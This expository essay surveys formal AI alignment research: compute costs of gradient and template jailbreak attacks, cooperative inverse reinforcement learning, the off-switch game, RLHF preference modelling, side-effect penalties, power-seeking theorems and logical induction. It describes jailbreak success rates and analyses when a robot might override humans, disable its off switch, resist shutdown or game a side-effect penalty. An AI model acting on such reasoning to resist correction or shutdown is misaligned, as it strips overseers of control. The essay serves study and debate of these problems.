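Breaking the largest model took 20 times the resources needed for the smallest when using gradients, but less than three times when using templates. Templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model within ten attempts. An evaluation that used only the gradient attack would therefore have greatly overstated how much size protected the model.

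Extra safety training had mixed effects as well. On a different model, Qwen3-4B, it raised the computation needed for the template attack only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. The gradient attack never reached a 50% success rate against the original version, but did so against the safety-trained one after 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on prompts in ordinary language, which the gradient attack's strings don't resemble. Kang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in images, where heavy training against one attack made others more effective.

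The compute needed for an attack is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether any of them is safe. The gradient attack took between 3 and 10 hours to run on 200 requests with one graphics card, or about one to three minutes per request, which would deter almost no one. The models were also small, and none of the attacks was adaptive. An automatic judge determined which attacks counted as successful, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, citing the study of judges.

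Counting operations also leaves out human effort. The templates take few operations to run partly because somebody has already worked out what to write. Counting queries missed the same kind of work in the phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied.

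## Did formal models of preference displace the question of what people value?

Researchers who want AI systems to act in people's interests need a description of those interests that they can program. Most have borrowed an approach from economics and represent what a person wants as a reward function, which gives every outcome a number that is higher the more the person likes it. This formalization led to a small body of theory about robots that are unsure what their owners want, and to a very different line of work that became the usual way to train chatbots.

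### A robot that has to find out its goal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The result depends on the reward function, and people often write bad ones. For example, if a vacuum robot earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it.

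*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior. A robot that adopted the inferred function as its own would learn to want coffee for itself from watching its owner make it each morning. The method also assumes that people act efficiently, but watching someone make coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly, because it never sees where the backup supplies are.

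"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ, the parameter that determines it. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it observes the human.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would infer a strong preference from this and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, because this loses 0.04 in the first step but increases the value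 of what the robot makes by 3.2.

### What an off switch is worth to the robot

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and the same colleagues examined whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, the robot's gain from waiting is

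$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. A human who judges perfectly would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 9 on average. The robot therefore gains 2 by leaving its off switch alone, even though it was 90% sure that the action was good.

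Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice 30% of the time:

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0.3 \times (-20) = 6.3 - 0.6 = 5.7$$

This is less than 7, so the robot does better by overriding the human. In this example, it should defer only if the error rate is below 2/11, or about 18%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed, more sensibly, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who wrongly stops the good action 20% of the time would let the bad one through only about 6% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7.1, compared with 6.8 under a flat 20% error rate.

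They accept that a robot should sometimes override people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is easy to correct but not very useful.

### Three objections

The main theorem assumes that the robot is uncertain about the reward function and counts the true one among the possibilities. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what happens if a programmer gets a sign wrong. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the robot's code contains 2 + 52θ instead, and the risky action looks better to it whatever the human does. The faulty robot causes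 a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.9, so the average is negative.

A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would lose reward. Hard-coding obedience helps because the human can then ask for the safe action and press the button if the robot does anything else, which yields 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately, and thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the same framework. Carey's objection is therefore to relying on the theorem for safety. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves listed misspecified models as future work.

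Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a second objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. In the example above, a robot that could find out for itself whether the action was worth +10 or −20 would get the same 9 without needing a human veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Yudkowsky argued that an AI can foresee this option from the start, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain. If the goals it considers possible don't include what people really want, learning more won't correct it.

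The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that considers only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers try to switch it off, the AI does best by staying on, finding out which theory is closest to the truth, and then making as many of that item as possible.

Russell replied in the same post that this AI starts out giving zero probability to everything people actually want, which a competent designer would avoid. He added that if errors in the AI's final estimate lost people only 0.1% of the achievable value, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values, even after the AI had gathered all the evidence it thought worth gathering. The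 post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

Russell also defended the approach as progress, because writing down a procedure for finding an answer is easier than guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but said this doesn't make a system with a badly chosen rule any easier to switch off. That seems right, and it means the off-switch theorem can't protect against a mistake in the learning rule.

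The third objection concerns the evidence that the robot learns from. Suppose someone orders tea every morning although coffee is available. This person may like tea and choose well, like coffee and always choose badly, or have no preference and act from habit. All three explanations fit every order equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour π:

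$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Watching a person for longer doesn't help, because this is provable even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Someone who pursues a reward R behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of R but plans as if they wanted R, and describing the second person takes almost no extra code. Some absurd explanations, such as that people want to do exactly what they do, are among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer than these, but they present this as a conjecture.

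They write that the result is "no reason for despair". People routinely judge that someone else has made a mistake, and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Researchers could build such assumptions into their models, as the off-switch game does by treating people as choosing well apart from a simple kind of random error. But deciding which of someone's choices are mistakes is a large part of deciding what they value, and the formal problem takes that decision as given.

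### A theory that stayed small

It's hard to see what this theory could have crowded out. In 2018, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* solved a larger version of the game, in which a robot helps a person cook without knowing the recipe, but described its methods as "still far" from aligning values in the real world. Critics also quickly attacked the theory's most important assumptions.

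Later work also changed the formal problem to address its difficulties. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with an only partly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard conditions for accepting correction across the settings the paper covers. It proposes several separate rewards, with safety ranked above the task.

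### Turning comparisons into scores

The second line of work grew out of similar ideas. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that their method could count as a special case of the cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better clip. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

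A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the choices into rewards. If A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the output with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Researchers train a neural network, the reward model, to assign rewards that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the AI system to produce output that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from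 Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the language models trained with it.

### How a split vote becomes one number

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a blunt answer and 40% always prefer a gentle one. In the pooled data, the blunt answer wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of

$$r_{\text{blunt}} - r_{\text{gentle}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

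The gap would be the same if all the raters were close to indifferent and each chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. Giving everyone the blunt answer would then do little harm, but with two firm groups it would displease two people in five every time. Researchers can't tell from the 0.41 gap which case they have. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they can't identify such groups from pairwise comparisons alone, however many they collect, and need rankings of three or more answers.

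Reinforcement learning then enlarges the majority's advantage. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If that model gave both answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy after training gives the blunt answer about 98% of the time.

Strength of preference can disappear as well. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator for whom A is always worth 1. B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the same advantage of 0.41, although the evaluator's own scores average 4 for B and 1 for A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out, however, that if one person compares the same options many times and chooses as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the frequencies show how strong the preference is. It's much less clear that this works when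 the comparisons come from a mixture of people.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, when there are more than two options, the method ranks them by the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal. Voting theory also implies that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

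Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a repair that keeps the comparisons but has the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on data from raters who had been told either to favour helpful answers or to favour harmless ones. The model detected the conflict automatically. When they penalized answers with widely spread scores, the model rated jailbroken answers higher much less often.

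Real raters do disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, either between raters or between raters and researchers. Two people drawn at random from a group split 60/40 would agree only 52% of the time, so the typical question seems to divide raters less than that. Current methods treat the remaining disagreement as noise and follow the majority. The raters also aren't representative of humanity. OpenAI reported that about half of its raters for one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and it had selected raters partly for agreeing with its researchers.

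Casper and colleagues call the use of a single reward function for a diverse society a fundamental limitation, meaning that fully overcoming it would take a different method. They still consider the existing method useful, as long as developers combine it with other safety measures.

### Whose preferences are they?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as the target of alignment. A preference ranking records what someone prefers but not why. It also assumes that people can compare any two options, although some choices involve values they can't weigh against each other. Christiano and colleagues had let raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, then excluded those pairs from the data. Preferences also change, and an AI that serves someone for years could influence how they change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept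 a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people readily trade considerations off against each other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the usual description of the method is wrong. Raters follow instructions to judge which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, and seldom report what they themselves want. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard for good assistants, and they think such a standard is a better target than anyone's preferences. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but whether it should do so is a separate question, and copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

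This answers part of the earlier criticism. If raters are applying a shared standard, some of their disagreement may be error, and averaging it away is sensible. It doesn't help where people dispute the standard itself, or where most raters miss a kind of harm that affects only a minority. It also gives whoever writes the instructions a great deal of influence. As of 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the wording of those instructions affects the results.

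### Still the standard method

The criticism has reached the textbooks without displacing the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published in August, calls Bradley-Terry the basis of the most common way to train reward models, and warns that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula:

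- People's preferences never run in a circle.
- A single number determines them.
- Only the difference between two rewards matters.
- It makes no difference who is judging.

The guide says that these are "often violated in practice".

Some newer methods add rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. Rubrics make some of the reasons for a preference explicit, but comparisons still help decide which rubrics are good. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both for predicting which of two answers people preferred. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines three training signals, and the only one that comes directly from people is a set of pairwise comparisons.

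Textbooks and research papers don't show which methods any particular laboratory used in 2025 or 2026. A company might now rely mostly on written principles, or on tasks where a program can check the answer, and use comparisons only for the rest.

Developers used the Bradley-Terry model to train products that people wanted, while defences against small perturbations have found little practical use. The Bradley-Terry model's success makes its omissions more serious, because a reward model that ignores a minority affects everyone who uses a chatbot trained with it.

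It is less clear whether the model also crowded out research on what people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that the dominant practice "has yet to absorb" the debates about preferences. But the method has given critics something precise to criticize. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies voting theory to the method, and a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), lists defences of it, including that it is "a decent utilitarian aligner".

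Critics would also need to show that researchers had a better problem to work on. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) rejects both preferences and values written out as text, and proposes richer models that represent people's reasons. It describes this alternative as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. A laboratory training a chatbot in 2022 could not have used it. But laboratories could have recorded which rater made each choice and checked whether the raters fell into groups, without a new theory of value.

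## What did theorems about power, side effects and ideal agents establish?

Since nobody could write down everything people value, some safety researchers looked for formal problems that didn't require this. They studied how a machine could avoid damage while pursuing a badly stated goal, whether most goals would lead a machine to resist being switched off, and how an ideal reasoner would think. Alexander Turner, who did much of the work on damage and on resistance to shutdown, later regarded a good part of it as a mistake.

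### A box in the corner

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If its reward depends only on delivering the box, it has no reason to go around the vase. Designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would need others for scratched furniture, spilled paint and everything else, so they wanted a general penalty for side effects.

Researchers usually ran their tests in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds laid out like a chessboard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of these, none larger than ten squares by ten, to illustrate eight safety problems. Each has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers want.

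*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a world where a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. It can push the box down into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. A hidden score subtracts 10 from the reward if the box ends up in the corner. The short route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, and the long route earns 43 on both. An agent that sees only the reward will take the short route because it earns 2 more points.

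*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed why penalizing any action that makes the starting position unreachable fails. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push it back, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box. It can't restore the exact starting position by either route, so both get the maximum penalty. The rule also penalizes breaking one vase as heavily as breaking a hundred, because both make the starting position unreachable.

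Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many situations the agent has put out of reach:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and S is the set of all possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

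Suppose there are 100 possible states. Pushing the box right puts 5 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.05β, and pushing it into the corner puts 40 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.40β. Pushing right takes a longer route that loses 2 extra points, so the agent will prefer it if the difference in penalties, 0.35β, is more than 2. This happens when β is above about 5.7.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with different penalties and rescaled the hidden score so that 1 meant taking the safe route and 0 meant leaving a box in the corner. Over 20 runs, agents with no penalty and agents with the simple penalty for irreversible actions both scored 0. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

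In a second world, the agent's behavior depended on how "doing nothing" was defined. A vase was moving along a conveyor belt and would break at the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. If the penalty compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, an intact vase counted as a side effect. Some agents therefore took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only removed this incentive.

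The agents never saw the hidden score, but the researchers used it to choose the best of eight values of β. This weakness in the results matters outside gridworlds, because a designer who had such a score for a real robot could use it as the reward.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured side effects by what the agent could still achieve. They gave it a set of extra reward functions and penalized any action that changed how well it could pursue them:

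$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Q_i(s, a) is the most extra reward i the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. They divided the penalty by the total the agent could collect after doing nothing, then multiplied it by a strength λ.

The extra rewards were random numbers, unrelated to boxes or vases. Five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in the box world. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that very different goals depend on many of the same things. For example, wedging a box into a corner interferes with any goal that requires the box to be elsewhere.

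The penalty applies to gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that is about to be shut down. A rule that punishes only losses would allow this, and relative reachability did in the paper's tests. The paper's own method left the switch alone when the agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, but the version that learned by trial and error disabled it.

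### Why work on side effects faded

Relative reachability requires comparing every state with every other. On a ten-by-ten grid, an agent and one box can be arranged in 9,900 ways, which gives about 98 million pairs. Adding a second identical box raises this to about 235 billion. Krakovna and colleagues said the exact measure was not tractable beyond gridworlds. They also worried about how to define inaction for tasks such as driving. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills anyway, so a penalty measured against inaction would not penalize spilling the coffee.

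The extra work required can't be the whole explanation, because Turner's method needed only a few extra reward functions. According to his website, TurnTrout, it also worked in a much larger and more chaotic game in 2020. But in the site's discussion of impact measures, he pointed out that the first person to set the penalty too low, or to remove it, could undo everyone else's caution. Limiting each agent's impact might also do little if the world went wrong gradually.

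Later developments in AI made the original examples look odd. In October 2024 Turner wrote that the proposed uses "seem quaint". He could hardly imagine a robot running on a language model understanding a request to clean a room and still smashing the vases to save time. It might break them through clumsiness, but a penalty on its goals wouldn't fix that. He thought the method might one day help get AI agents to check with people before drastic actions, or that people might simply ask them to instead.

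The gridworlds had also influenced which problems got attention. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, supervision of systems that people can't easily check, and problems involving several agents because these were harder to build as gridworlds, not because they thought them unimportant. They defended the small worlds by arguing that an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated. That is reasonable for an agent that learns everything from reward, but less convincing for a language model, which may have learned that people value vases yet be unable to interpret an X on a grid.

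Some work still builds on the gridworlds and on Turner's penalty. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts language models into text versions of the gridworlds without telling them the goal or what counts as safe. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* pairs five of the gridworlds with five office tasks that contain the same dangers, such as moving a database, so it can at least test whether results transfer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses Turner's penalty but adjusts its strength while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This addresses the problem of choosing the strength in advance, but the method still needs some way to recognize a bad outcome.

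### Three end states against one

Turner's penalty discouraged gaining power. He next asked whether most goals would give a machine a reason to gain it. People had argued informally for years that staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, while critics replied that this just projects human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a leading conference in 2021, turned the informal argument into theorems.

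The theorems concern an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Suppose going left leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever, and going right lets it choose among three. If the agent cares only about its average reward over the very long run, it will head for the end state with the highest reward. When all four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so

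$$P(\text{right is optimal}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

If the left-hand state represents being shut down and the right-hand side has 999 end states, accepting shutdown is optimal only one time in a thousand.

The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders, and the largest lands on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, and the two sets don't overlap with the remaining outcomes, then at least as many reorderings of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

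They defined the power of a state s as the average, over many reward functions R, of how well an agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can't change where it already is. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the power after going left is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power after going right is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

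Leading to a state with more power doesn't always make an action optimal. The paper gives a small world where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a longer route to reward.

In the Pac-Man example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though most are unrelated to the game's actual score.

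The paper shows that incentives to avoid shutdown can follow from the structure of a world, without any human-like drive to survive. It states that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that the theory doesn't yet explain when one agent's power would come at the expense of others.

### From shuffled rewards to trained systems

Counting all 24 orders equally is a poor guide to what a designer would choose. Someone who wants a robot to accept shutdown can look for one of the six orders that favour it. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it might be hard to find one without bad incentives. They also acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal and that agents can observe only part of the world in most real tasks, but they expected their main conclusions to hold anyway.

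Turner came to think there was a more basic problem. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he called maximizing an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for alignment. He later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that systems trained by reinforcement learning don't in general try to obtain reward. During training, reward controls how strongly the algorithm adjusts the network after each action. A robot rewarded for reaching one of the four end states might learn to aim for that state, or only learn a habit of turning right. The theorems describe an agent that compares all four states and picks the best, but training may never produce such an agent.

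A 2024 memo on TurnTrout argues against using counts of possible functions to predict what training will produce, and borrows an example from other critics of such arguments. In the example, a network learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. An astronomical number of functions fit any 992 of these problems, and one picked at random would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 tries. But networks trained on only 992 problems do learn to add. Training heavily favours some functions over others, so the share of functions with some property is a poor guide to what training will produce.

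In the memo, Turner argued against the claim that AI systems will probably learn to scheme against people, and in a footnote he called his two power-seeking papers "irrelevant counting arguments". The addition example undercuts any direct inference from "most reward functions" to "most trained systems", but it doesn't refute the theorems or show that trained systems will be safe. Turner still worried about people deliberately turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects.

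He also described what the work had cost. The memo says that he "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", and in October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper because it might mislead people. (He was still proud of the mathematics. His thesis contained 281 theorems.)

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner recalls that in 2019 the researcher Daniel Filan advised him to put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. The idea made him uncomfortable, so he stayed with "more comfortable work with well-defined boundaries" and the satisfaction of proving one theorem after another. He thought he should have stopped working on both side effects and power much earlier. This is unusually direct evidence of crowding out, because Turner named something he could have done instead.

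It is one person's account, written after he became enthusiastic about a rival theory of how AI systems acquire values. His explanation also differs between the 2022 essay, where he blames his own taste for tidy problems, and the 2024 memo, where he blames a mistaken belief about reward that he had picked up from the field. Both may be true, but a researcher who avoids tidy problems could still hold the mistaken belief.

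### What defenders keep

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the requirement that agents be optimal. Their results require only a retargetable procedure, meaning one that chooses differently when someone changes its goal or some other setting. In the example with four end states, an agent might pick at random among those with a reward above some threshold. Over all 24 orders of the rewards, it treats the end states alike, so it goes right three-quarters of the time. So does an agent that looks for the lowest reward. The result doesn't apply to an agent that turns left whatever the rewards are, because that agent isn't retargetable.

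Turner thinks this version has a chance of applying to realistic systems. He wrote on TurnTrout that it is informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds a plan produces. It does not establish whether training produces such decision-makers.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to connect the theorems to training. It considers a trained agent in a new situation where it could be shut down. The training data don't determine how the agent values states it has never visited, so swapping the values of shutdown and another new state wouldn't change any reward it received in training. The agent can collect the other state's reward repeatedly, but the reward for shutdown only once. With γ = 0.95, a state worth 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total, so the reward for shutdown would have to be more than 20 times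 the per-step reward for shutdown to be the better choice.

This matches the real problem better, since it counts only goals that are consistent with training. But it assumes that the agent has learned a goal of this kind, and the addition example suggests that not everything consistent with the training data is equally likely. Observing how real systems behave when they face shutdown would provide better evidence than either argument.

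Philosophers have since examined what the theorems show. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges their use to support claims that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but argues that this idea often predicts little. For example, if one option brings more money and another brings more allies, neither gives more power for every purpose. The prediction is stronger if an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal.

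The theorems were also useful for persuading other researchers. In the comments on Turner's 2022 essay, a researcher who had worked on side effects agreed that the penalties were of little use for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, but defended the power-seeking work. The researcher had often sent the paper to colleagues at DeepMind, because a formal conference paper persuaded machine-learning specialists better than an informal essay did. Turner worried about this kind of influence, since a formal proof can make a prediction more convincing without supporting it.

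### Prices for unproved sentences

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on the theory of ideal agents. One problem it worked on was how to reason about mathematical questions that nobody has answered yet. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. On that assumption, the probability that some distant digit of π is a 7 must be 0 or 1, since the answer follows from the definition of π. A more sensible estimate for someone who hasn't calculated the digit is 10%.

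The institute's answer was *Logical Induction* (2016), which *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes as a prediction market in logical sentences. Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence, and a share in a true sentence is worth $1. A program keeps producing proofs, which limit what shares can be worth. For example, if it proves that P and Q can't both be true, a share in P and a share in Q are together worth at most $1.

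The traders are computer programs that must choose their trades reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the market charges 5 cents for a share in each of 1,000 claims that some digit is a 7, and a tenth of the claims are true. A trader that buys one share in each pays $50 and eventually collects $1 for each true claim, or about $100. It can repeat this forever by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. A market that no trader can exploit must therefore eventually charge about 10 cents for such claims.

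The main theorem is that a computer program can run such a market. On day n, the program combines the first n traders, each with a limited budget, into one. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, however the undecided sentences turn out. The total gain over all days is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

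The prices therefore settle over time, obey the laws of probability in the limit, and can reflect patterns among mathematical statements before anyone proves them.

The program needs only finite computing power on any given day, but the amount is impractically large, because a hundred undecided sentences can be true or false in up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The guarantee also has no deadline, so a price could be badly wrong for a billion days before it improved. The theorem proves that good reasoning about unsolved mathematics has a consistent definition that a machine could satisfy in principle, but it is not a result about the machines people build.

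### Solving it first with unlimited computing power

Nate Soares, who then led the institute, defended this kind of work in 2015 with an example from chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by examining every possible sequence of moves. No real machine could do that, but programmers spent the next decades approximating it, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion. Soares argued that anyone who couldn't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand it, and should start by resolving that confusion.

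The argument holds for chess, because practical chess programs also searched ahead through possible moves. But there's no general reason a practical solution should resemble the ideal one. For example, the network that learned addition from 992 examples isn't obviously an approximation of any ideal reasoner.

An action that increases an ideal agent's power can reduce the power of an agent with limited computation, as an appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper on power shows. An agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two end states, or right, where there are three. Two of the three states on the right can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10), and every other action leads to the third. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an ideal agent has power 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that has to discover the actions by trial and error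 will almost never find the two rare ones, so its power is only 1/2 on the right, compared with 2/3 on the left.

Turner raised a broader objection in his 2024 memo, which named the institute. He argued that early theorists had chosen their problems using mistaken assumptions about how AI would work, and that adapting those problems to modern networks works poorly. A defender could fairly reply that logical induction was never meant as a design for a network. But its benefit is then a reduction in confusion, which is harder to check because it has no test comparable to whether a chess program wins its games.

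### Too little progress or too little time?

The institute has publicly given different reasons for its changes of direction. In November 2018 it announced that it had begun new lines of research the year before, alongside its work on ideal agents, and would keep most results private by default. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on those newer lines and said its leaders were looking for more promising ones. It had lost confidence in research that outsiders couldn't read, not specifically in the published theory of ideal agents.

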